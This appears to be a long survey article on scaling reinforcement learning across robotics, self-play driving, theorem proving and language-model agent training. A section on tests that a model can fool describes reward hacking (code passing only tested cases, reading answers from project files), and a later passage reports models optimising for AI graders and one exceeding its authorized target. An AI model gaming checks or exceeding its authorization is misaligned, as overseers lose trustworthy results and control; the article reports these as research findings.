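In simulated tests with simpler robots, such as grippers and four-legged robots, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO. On humanoids and robot hands it was clearly better, even though PPO received four times as many steps and about three times the computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the number of joints explains the difference. PPO trains only on the current policy's behavior, which covers a narrow part of what a body with 29 joints can do. In a test with a simulated hand, the stored experience covered a much wider range of finger movements than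 new play from the final policy.

Seo and colleagues also beat PPO with off-policy algorithms, but their training usually sped up with more updates per simulated step, whereas FlashSAC benefited from fewer. Their starting network was about a tenth the size of FlashSAC's. On rough ground, their simulator was often the slow part of training, so it was worthwhile to learn more from each step.

Wu and colleagues started from FlashSAC and asked which of its safeguards still help when data is plentiful. Limiting the size of the parameters helped when a few copies supplied the experience, but often held the learner back when thousands did. Many versions of SAC also train two critics and use the lower prediction, to guard against overestimates. Dropping one critic helped with some object-handling tasks but gave less consistent results for a humanoid on rough ground. The one change that helped almost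 everywhere was to train more often on recent experience, with this weight for each stored step:

weight = max(w_min, 1 − age / T)

A step whose age is half of T gets half the weight of a new one, and w_min keeps the weight of old steps above zero. The resulting algorithm, WarpSAC, trained a real G1 to walk on flat ground in about 35 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for FlashSAC on the same machine. The 55 minutes can't be compared with the 20 that Kim and colleagues report, because the two teams used different graphics cards and training setups.

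Even with thousands of copies running, an algorithm that learned more from each step cut training on a humanoid by a factor of five to nine. This is a direct test, although Kim and colleagues were testing their own algorithm. Each simulated humanoid step takes little compute, but PPO needed so many more steps that the total became significant.

### Gigaflow: 9,500 years of driving in ten days

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a traffic simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds on eight GPUs, and each world has up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A single network with six million parameters controls all of them, so it learns by driving among copies of itself. It never trains on human driving.

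Gigaflow gives each road user random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and stopping at red lights, so that the policy doesn't learn to expect every driver to behave identically. Some drivers end up cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to cope with neighbors whose intentions it cannot see.

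Gigaflow simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps an hour, or 42 years of driving, counting each road user separately. That is about 1,000 years a day, more than five times the rate of OpenAI's 2018 system. A full training run covers a trillion steps, or 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometers of driving, in under ten days. At the cloud prices Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote, a run would cost less than $8,000.

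Simulated driving takes so little compute that Gigaflow can skip up to 80% of the steps and train on the rest. Most driving is uneventful, and the critic predicts it almost perfectly, so there is little to learn from it. Gigaflow therefore skips the steps whose outcomes came closest to the critic's predictions.

Some skills appeared only after billions of steps of practice. In one test, an obstacle blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove properly, but only those on the right got past the obstacle. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. At Gigaflow's speed, a billion steps take about 14 minutes and 100 billion take about 23 hours.

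The finished policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. nuPlan and Waymax build their scenarios from recordings of real traffic. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios the policy had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, the benchmark's own cars drove into the policy's car or the scenario started with vehicles overlapping.

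In a long-running simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per crash reported to the police. The comparison isn't fair, because for this test the researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and gave every simulated driver weights that put safety first. The simulated car also met no debris, bad weather or human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their results cannot support claims about physical roads until someone transfers such a policy to a real car.

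### A reproduction in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system, which it hopes to run in real traffic there. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator, with a detailed map of Tartu. They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single GPU. One was close to Gigaflow's design with an added memory layer, and the other was a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Both had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's.

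| | Gigaflow-style network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA driving score, test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA driving score, longest routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Collision rate in Waymax | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

These results don't refute Gigaflow, since the Tartu policies had much less practice and smaller networks. Gigaflow also trained on CARLA's maps, which the Tartu policies had never seen. The Tartu transformer ran more slowly than the other Tartu network and got only an eleventh as much practice in a similar amount of time, yet it had half as many collisions in Waymax.

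Other failures came from the rewards. In training, a car lost reward if it crossed the stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lanes entering the intersection. The transformer sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and ran the light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalizes a car that has already crossed the line when the light changes.

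Sisask and colleagues tested the transformer on several traffic rules in scenarios they built themselves:

- In 128 turns that began in the wrong lane, the policy changed to the correct lane before turning in all but one. For left turns it changed only one to three seconds beforehand.
- When two cars approached a junction where one had to give way, they never collided. But in 59% of the 63 cases, the car with the right of way was the one that yielded. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the result changed in only one case.
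- The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them 15% of the time, and usually passed behind them instead of stopping.

The policy learned the rules that its rewards supported, such as being in the correct lane for the next waypoint. It had no reward for giving way at a line, and two copies of the policy could work out which car went first without following the legal rule.

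In early experiments, the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, so Sisask and colleagues limited their grip. They also gave each car a hidden random error in its steering and acceleration. Without those errors, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls differently.

### Driving among strangers

Self-play can make a policy too dependent on partners that behave as it does. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a self-play policy trained in PufferDrive on 1,000 difficult scenes taken from real traffic. It scored 59.5 out of 100 when other cars used the same policy, 46.7 when they followed a simple rule-based model, and 38.8 when they replayed the recorded movements of human drivers. The researchers conclude that the policy overfitted to its training partners.

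That is probably right, but overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Recorded cars don't react to anyone, and two rule-based planners that had never trained with partners also lost about a third of their scores when driving among them. The self-play policy still beat both planners in every kind of traffic in these difficult scenes. Its rewards were also simpler than Gigaflow's and didn't vary between drivers, so it had met less variety in training.

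Human data may help reduce the difference between self-play and human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this difference as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and rewards the learner for acting as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded driving.

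### The price of a camera's view

Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars as numbers, much as OpenAI Five received the state of the game. Simulators that supply such numbers can run millions of steps a second. A real car has to work out its surroundings from sensors such as cameras, and simulating realistic camera images is far slower. Two papers from 2026 describe a compromise in which the simulator draws each car's view as plain colored boxes and lines.

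Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built Gigapixel, which runs at about 50,000 steps a second on one GPU. Its renderer is roughly 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs realistic images of real streets. Once images could be rendered this quickly, the large network that had to interpret them became the bottleneck, and reinforcement learning needed too many steps to be practical.

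Rowe and colleagues therefore trained a small teacher policy on positions for 25 billion steps. A larger student policy then drove using pictures and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in its place at each moment. In a test with a small network, this method reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from pictures. The full-size student needed only 150 million steps. The team used reinforcement learning for the teacher, even though it needs many more steps, because steps with positions took much less compute than steps with pictures.

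To adapt the student from drawings to photographs, the researchers retrained the part that interprets images, using pairs of real photos and matching drawings. In HUGSIM, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. On a second benchmark that uses real camera images, the student scored 50.1 and the network trained on human driving scored 48.3, but a version trained on human driving plus simulated recoveries from mistakes reached 54.7. The drawn world leaves out debris, weather and lighting, so the student could not learn about them there.

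Another drawback of copying a teacher is that the teacher knows about cars and people hidden behind buildings. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called Alberti without a teacher, using self-play directly on drawn pictures for 50 billion steps. To make this practical, they used a faster renderer, four tiny images per step and a small network. The renderer can supply up to 500,000 steps a second on one H100, a high-end data-center GPU. In training, 32 of these GPUs processed about 1.3 million steps a second, or about 41,000 each. Gigaflow processed about 150,000 per GPU on an older model, but it used positions instead of pictures.

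Alberti drove almost as well as a similar policy trained on positions, but it caused more collisions and ran red lights about six times as often in medium traffic. Yin and colleagues suggest that traffic lights were too small in its pictures, covering only a few pixels. On road layouts taken from real recordings, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, against 72% for the best policy trained on positions. It also slowed down before blind corners whether or not a car was hidden there. A policy that received all positions sped up when the corner was empty, which a camera would not have shown. Alberti has so far driven only in drawings, and Yin and colleagues leave real camera images for later work.

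### "430,000 times faster than real time"

Genesis, an open-source physics simulator released in December 2024, was advertised as simulating a robot arm 430,000 times faster than real time on one RTX 4090. The figure is a total across many copies of the arm, which together ran 43 million steps a second, each covering a hundredth of a second of simulated time. Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, objected that the arm in this benchmark stood still almost the whole time and wasn't checked for collisions with itself. In Tao's own tests, in which robots moved and handled objects, Genesis ran far more slowly.

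A physics simulator has little to calculate for an arm at rest, because much of its work is finding and resolving contacts. Rudin and colleagues measured this effect with walking robots. Simulation took about twice as long in the first minutes of training as at the end, because at first the robots stood close together and kept falling. Simulation speed therefore depends on how well the robots walk, as well as on the software and the graphics card.

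Gigaflow runs at 360,000 times real time on eight GPUs, which is close to the Genesis figure, but the two simulators perform different calculations. Gigaflow's cars drive on a flat map, and according to *SHRED* (2026), its pedestrians move by the same simplified steering formula as its cars.

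## Language-model agents: fast practice with proof checkers, slow practice on computer tasks

A language model acts by writing text, so its simulator has to be a program that works out what the text does. For mathematics written as code, a proof checker can do this. For software, a test suite runs the model's code and compares the results with the correct ones. For longer jobs, the model gets a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can open files and run commands without damaging anything outside. Proof checking is exact, like the rules of chess, and easy to repeat millions of times, while a single attempt at a job in a sandbox can last an hour.

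### Comparing attempts at the same task

Reinforcement learning usually starts after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of human writing. The model then tries each task several times, usually 8 or 16, and the training system scores every attempt. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, describe an algorithm called GRPO as the standard for open models. It computes each attempt's advantage from the other attempts at the same task:

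A_i = (r_i − r_mean) / s

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, r_mean is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and that of the failing ones less likely, much as Karpathy's program did with won and lost points in Pong.

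If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so practice helps only on tasks the model solves some of the time.

### AlphaProof: mathematics as a game for one player

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proving mathematical theorems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof's simulator is Lean, a proof checker in which people write theorems and proofs as code.

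A position in this game is a list of facts already established and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short piece of code that changes the position, for example by splitting a goal into two easier ones. Lean either computes the new position or returns an error. The agent loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. The attempt ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

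A network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses both outputs to choose which lines to explore. Since the number of possible tactics is unlimited, the search gets six at a time from the network, and more in promising positions.

All this works as it does in chess because the checker is exact. The program can save any position and come back to it, and thousands of machines can work on separate problems. A proof that Lean verifies in training is valid everywhere, so there is no gap like the one between a simulated floor and a real one. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a "single-player game" in a perfect simulation. AlphaProof has no opponent to answer, so it never has to commit to a move and grows one search tree for the whole attempt.

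But mathematics has no fixed starting position and no opponent that improves with the learner, so DeepMind needed a huge stock of problems and a way to pick those of the right difficulty. It trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and the model produced several translations of each, for a total of about 80 million formal problems. Many were inaccurate, and when experts checked translations of 50 Olympiad problems, they judged 60% correct. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

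A program called the matchmaker chose the problems and had AlphaProof try to disprove them in half of the attempts. In the settings Hubert and colleagues published, it gave full weight to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only sometimes, a tenth of that weight to problems AlphaProof kept failing, and a thousandth to those it had proved 12 times in a row. The limit on each search was initially 250 simulations and rose by 17% for every recent failure on that problem, up to 16,000.

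AlphaProof did not learn from its failed attempts, whereas AlphaZero learned from the losing side of every game. AlphaProof therefore needed some skill at the start, which it got from pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then training on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

The main training run made 1 million updates of 4,096 examples each, compared with AlphaZero's 700,000 updates of the same size. It took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. AlphaZero's chess games took about 1,900 chip-days on much older chips. Hubert and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, but 80,000 TPU-days spread over 80 million problems is about 86 seconds of one chip's time per problem. Translating the problems took even more, about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project.

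### What AlphaProof could solve

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which was one point short of gold and the first medal-level score by an AI system. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each one it solved, far longer than contestants get.

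It spent that time training. Hubert and colleagues had a language model write hundreds of thousands of variations on the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and then ran reinforcement learning on those alone. The table gives the share of problems solved on two tests that AlphaProof had not trained on, one with 258 past Olympiad problems and the other with 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

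| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variations, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variations, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setting in the last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the one in the first and solves at most about twice as many problems. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 Olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. Even with that much computing, AlphaProof solved only about 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

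### What happens during an attempt at a software task

*Sandman* (2026), a paper about a sandbox service for training agents, describes the usual procedure. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and a sandbox containing the software project. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. When it stops, the training system extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the project in another sandbox, and runs the tests there, using the result as the reward.

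Such attempts vary in length. *Li²SAO* (2026) allows up to 300 turns and one hour. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning software was developed around games and physics simulators and often assumes that every action takes the same time. In a sandbox, one command may list a folder's files and the next may run a program for half an hour.

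In *ProRL Agent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an attempt into setting up the sandbox, running the agent and checking the result. Setup time depends mostly on disks and networks, and the agent's running time mostly on the GPUs that generate its text. Checking a mathematical answer takes milliseconds, but running a full test suite can take several minutes.

Individual commands are usually quick, averaging 0.28 seconds in *Orchard* (2026) and 0.42 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' system. At 0.42 seconds, 50 commands add 21 seconds to an attempt. Even small delays slow practice. When Zhang and colleagues went back to an older method that took 0.78 seconds per command, their eight GPUs completed 0.29 attempts per second instead of 0.37.

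Text generation takes most of the time in typical coding practice. Chen, Cheang and Patel found that it was the largest part of an attempt in the training runs they measured with long-reasoning models. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the agent's own work took up most of an attempt. Setup and checking were short on average but occasionally very long.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports the opposite balance. Running tools took 54% to 73% of the time for every model tested, and generating text took the rest. These were tests of finished models, not training runs, and they had a time limit that mostly restricted how much code an agent could run. The balance therefore depends on the job, since an agent spends more of its time waiting when it runs long programs than when it edits a few files.

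Either way, producing the attempts takes far longer than learning from them. In one experiment, *PEARL* (2026) trained a small model on software tasks, and producing the attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though it used four times as many GPUs as the updates.

### A hundred million attempts in four weeks

One of the largest reinforcement learning runs with published figures trained Beam, an open-weight model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, with 110,000 attempts in progress at once. The tasks covered software, mathematics, science, competitive programming and, late in the run, web search.

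These figures give a rough length for an attempt. A hundred million attempts in four weeks is about 41 per second, so if 110,000 were always in progress, each lasted about 44 minutes on average. The true average was probably somewhat shorter, because the total exceeded 100 million and fewer than 110,000 may have been running at times.

The table compares the run with those of AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. The figures for OpenAI Five assume 45-minute matches at half speed and the published 250 years of play a day.

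| | AlphaZero (chess) | OpenAI Five | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games or attempts | 44 million | about 530 million | over 100 million |
| In progress at once | 5,000 | about 180,000 | 110,000 |
| Time for one | 3.7 seconds | 1.5 hours | about 44 minutes |
| Completed per second | 1,360 | about 34 | about 41 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 180 days | 4 weeks |

Although its attempts were slow, Beam made more than twice as many as AlphaZero played chess games. Like OpenAI, Reflection AI made up for the slowness by running more than 100,000 attempts at once. This takes a lot of hardware, because each GPU in the Beam run supported only about ten attempts at a time, while a single graphics card can run 4,096 copies of Craftax along with the learner. One reason for the difference is that the GPU has to keep the text of every unfinished attempt in memory.

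An attempt used about four minutes of one GPU's time, which costs about seven cents for every dollar of the GPU's hourly price. At an illustrative $4 an hour, an attempt would cost 28 cents and the whole run about $28 million, excluding sandboxes. At the 2018 cloud prices quoted for OpenAI Five, a 45-minute match cost about three cents.

### What pretraining supplies

AlphaZero could start learning from random parameters because every game between two bad players still has a result. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish, which never passes a test. Every attempt would get a reward of 0, so every advantage would be 0 too.

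Pretraining gives the model enough skill to succeed sometimes. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens of text, code and scientific material, counting repeats. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 136,000 years to read that much. That is about three times the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played.

Later practice improves abilities a model already has. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 293 software tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, rose from 9.6% to 18%. Du and colleagues raised a much stronger model's score on the same test from 64.0% to 70.4%.

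Some of the improvement carries over to other kinds of work. Beam's score on a test of difficult web searches rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through the run, before it had practiced any search tasks. Its scores were still rising when the run ended.

### Tests that a model can fool

Lean rejects every faulty proof, but a test suite catches only the faults that its tests cover. A model can pass the tests by writing code that handles just the tested cases, or by finding the answer in the project's files. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the Tartu driving policy that swerved around the stop line is another example.

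Reflection AI started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million after removing those that were too easy, too hard or badly checked. For the software tasks, it deleted later versions of the code that contained the solution and ran the final tests in a separate environment. Submissions that passed the tests got no reward if another language model judged them to be cheating. Du and colleagues hide a project's history and restrict network access while the agent works. Chess programs don't need these safeguards, and an agent could still find a shortcut that gets past them.

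### Idle trainers and outdated attempts

Language models make it harder to keep the generating and learning machines in step, as OpenAI Five had to, because attempts vary so much in length. If the learner waits for every attempt in a batch, one slow attempt delays training. In one run that Chen, Cheang and Patel describe, a single attempt took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours.

In each of four measured runs with large open models, the GPUs that made the updates were idle for much of the time. One run used 192 GPUs to generate attempts and 64 to learn from them. The learner could process 2.75 attempts per second but received only 1.95, so it waited 30% of the time. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the system started more attempts than it needed and threw away 60% of them.

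In another run the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems on all 16 tries, so it could learn nothing from them, and the learner was idle 74% of the time. Adding GPUs to generate text would have reduced the idle time only by producing more useless attempts. Self-play avoids this difficulty because an opponent of equal strength doesn't stay too easy for long.

Adding copies can also overload the sandboxes. When Chen, Cheang and Patel tried to run 960 attempts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. The cause was a limit on their account with the sandbox provider, and larger numbers worked once the provider raised it.

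The usual remedy for idle learners is asynchronous training, in which the learner makes updates while other attempts are still running. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers of that large open-weight model adopted it because waiting had left their GPUs idle for long periods. The drawback is staleness, meaning that the learner trains on text from older versions of the policy. New parameters may also arrive in the middle of an attempt, so different versions write different parts of it. In Beam's run, the policy that wrote the text was on average five versions old by the time the text reached the learner.

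Training systems limit the damage from old data in ways that resemble OpenAI's. In two of their runs, Chen, Cheang and Patel rejected attempts more than 16 updates old. GLM-5's training applies a clipping rule, similar to the limit in PPO, to text whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it.

Another method is to cut long attempts into pieces, as OpenAI did with Dota 2 matches. *AgentMath* (2025) trains a model to solve mathematics problems using code. It generates one limited segment of each attempt per round and continues unfinished attempts later, which made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast.

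With software tasks, the sandbox has to be preserved between the pieces of an attempt. When the attempt resumes, the new policy starts from an older policy's half-finished edits, which it might never have made itself. If the attempt then fails, the update also penalizes the new policy for the old one's mistakes. Chen, Cheang and Patel suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs, but they did not run a comparison without it. OpenAI Five's policies also took over matches in progress, but they could learn from rewards during the match, while a software agent usually gets one reward at the end.

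### Language models that imitate the environment

If real websites and sandboxes are slow, a language model can simulate them. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system built at Meta that does this. The agent writes an action, such as a click on a search button, and a second language model predicts what would appear next. The second model also decides whether the agent has completed the task, which determines the reward.

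The researchers trained this second model on recordings of agents using the real environments. Before each prediction, it reasons about what the action would do, using the history of the attempt and similar recorded examples. It describes a web page as a short list of its elements, which takes much less text than the page's code. It also invents new tasks based on those the agent solves about half the time.

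The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena uses realistic websites.

| | Real practice only (80,000 steps) | Imitation only | Imitation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

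A short period of real practice after the imitation beat long real practice in all three. Across all the agents and algorithms tested on WebShop and ALFWorld, it won nine of 12 comparisons. On WebArena, DreamGym cut the training effort to between a third and a fifth. The paper's text gives success rates there above 30%, but its results table shows 9% to 15%, so the 30% probably refers to the improvement over other methods. The "imitation only" agents also depended indirectly on real experience, through the recordings used to train the second model.

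The imitation makes errors that a real environment would not. When the researchers removed the history of the attempt, the predicted pages drifted off topic and contradicted earlier ones. When they removed the reasoning step, the model produced more false details, and the agent's success rate on WebArena fell from 13.3% to 7.3%. Even with the complete system, agents trained only in the imitation scored lower on ALFWorld than those with real practice in all six comparisons. Running more copies would not help, as with an inaccurate robot simulator.

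Agents trained on one kind of website did fairly well on the other, but their performance dropped sharply on ALFWorld's household tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not test software engineering, which would probably be harder to simulate. To predict test results, the model would have to work out what the code does without running it, and a single mistake could lead it to reward a broken program.

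## Whether a learner's inefficiency still matters when practice is cheap

Greg Brockman concluded from the first version of OpenAI Five that once you have a simulation of a problem and can run it at a large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this" (Clayton, *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day*). At the time, his bots could use only five of Dota 2's 115 heroes.

Berner and colleagues hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies could run at once. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the rules provide a clear score and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. Most of the work people want AI systems to do has neither a clear score nor such an opponent.

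### The people on each side

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he argues, programs with built-in human knowledge eventually lost to search and learning, two general methods that improve with more computation. On this view, how much practice a learner needs matters little, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

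In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work at DeepMind, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI developers have nearly exhausted what models can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that further progress has to come from agents' own experience. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to an unnamed person who knows his plans, cited by Kahn (2026) in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, he wants the company to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Some of his former colleagues founded Reflection AI, the company that trained Beam.

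Critics accept that such programs become strong but doubt that the strength means much. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) discusses Frostbite, an Atari game about jumping between ice floes. An early deep reinforcement learning program practiced it for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practiced for two. The person could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or touching every floe exactly once, whereas the program would have needed retraining for each.

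François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because unlimited practice lets a developer bring a system to any level of skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. One of his examples is OpenAI Five. Despite all its practice, it lost to ordinary players within days of its public release, though fewer than 1% of the teams that tried beat it.

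The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in 2018 to the idea that AlphaZero had learned from nothing. He pointed out that its designers had supplied the tree search, and he took its success as evidence for building structure into a learner.

### What the argument needs

Suppose a learner needs a thousand times as much practice as a person. That is harmless if six premises hold:

1. Somebody can build a simulator close enough to the real task.
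2. A program can score the results correctly.
3. Adding copies shortens training enough.
4. The learner keeps improving as its practice grows.
5. Somebody can afford the computation.
6. The final skill is what matters, and the speed of adapting to something new is not.

Chess meets all the conditions under which a learner's inefficiency matters little, since its rules are exact and don't change. Few other tasks do, and inefficiency matters again wherever one of the conditions fails.

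### Faithful simulators and correct scores

Researchers usually guard against an inaccurate simulator by varying the physics between copies, but this covers only the errors they anticipated. Vedder's more ambitious proposal, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is to build the simulator from measurements of the real place, practice there and then transfer the policy to the real place. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, learning first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning in simulators. But he says this research remains to be done, and he notes that robotics has no equivalent of the internet's text to start from.

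People are harder to simulate than floors, and Silver and Sutton concede much of this point. They place the game-playing programs in an "era of simulation" that never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They want agents to learn in the real world instead, for example a health assistant that receives readings from a person's wearable device.

The throughput formula also applies in the real world, with the speed fixed at 1. An assistant with a million users gathers a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which is fifteen times the rate of OpenAI Five in 2018. But if the result of some advice takes a month to appear, and each update has to wait for results from the previous one, 1,000 updates will take 83 years, however many users there are. Earlier signals, such as how someone slept last night, would shorten this, much as gold and hero deaths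 did in Dota 2. A learner in the real world therefore has a strong reason to learn more from each result, so sample efficiency matters more in Silver and Sutton's program than it did in AlphaZero.

If people score a learner's practice, the learner inherits their mistakes. Kahn gives the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators thought was a blunder but which turned out to be a key to winning. People grading single moves would have trained the program not to play it. In Go, the final result corrects such mistakes, but an essay or a business plan has no final result that a program can read.

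If another AI model does the scoring, the learner may learn to produce what that model rates highly, even when it isn't what users want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what its user wanted, and as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he reports that most of the user feedback was also negative. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces large improvements in the previous version's understanding of users' intent. It also reports a test in which that version never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. A model can pass the developer's measure of good judgment and still disappoint its users.

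### Copies, plateaus and money

Past the critical batch size, adding copies of the simulation saves little training time. Harder tasks are generally thought to have a larger critical batch size, so they can use more copies, and the Dota measurements support this. But a more efficient learner can still finish much sooner, as FlashSAC did on humanoid robots.

The premise that learners keep improving with more practice has the least support. Craftax policies barely gained from ten times as much practice until researchers improved the network and its training setup. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five's original policy also leveled off, at a lower skill than Rerun, which had far less practice. Those who trust in scale can fairly reply that people found a fix in each case and that more practice then helped, but the fix was to improve the learner.

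The two camps come closest to agreeing about money. A trillion steps of simulated driving cost under $8,000, so nobody needs to worry about that learner's inefficiency. Language-model agents cost far more per attempt, and Vedder writes that most of the computation used to train these models now goes into reinforcement learning. At that scale, halving the practice a model needs could save many millions of dollars.

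Some researchers study sample efficiency on small budgets. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde calls it the most important problem in AI. He trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand visual puzzles in an hour and a half, using one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the test puzzles, but the same approach solved only 7% of a harder set.

### A test built from unfamiliar games

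The last premise, that only final skill counts, holds when the task stays the same, but Dota 2's publisher kept releasing new versions. OpenAI moved its policy to the current version eight days before the match against the world champions. Training from scratch took about two months, so Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of their twenty major changes would have stretched a ten-month project to 40 months. They instead used a method they call surgery, which converts a trained network to fit the changed game so that it can continue training. Surgery made the slow adaptation manageable, but the network still needed more practice after every change.

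Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how quickly a system learns something new. In March 2026 the foundation launched its third test, in which the player has to work out unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected games in which random play would win a level more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it.

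The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number a fairly good human tester took:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

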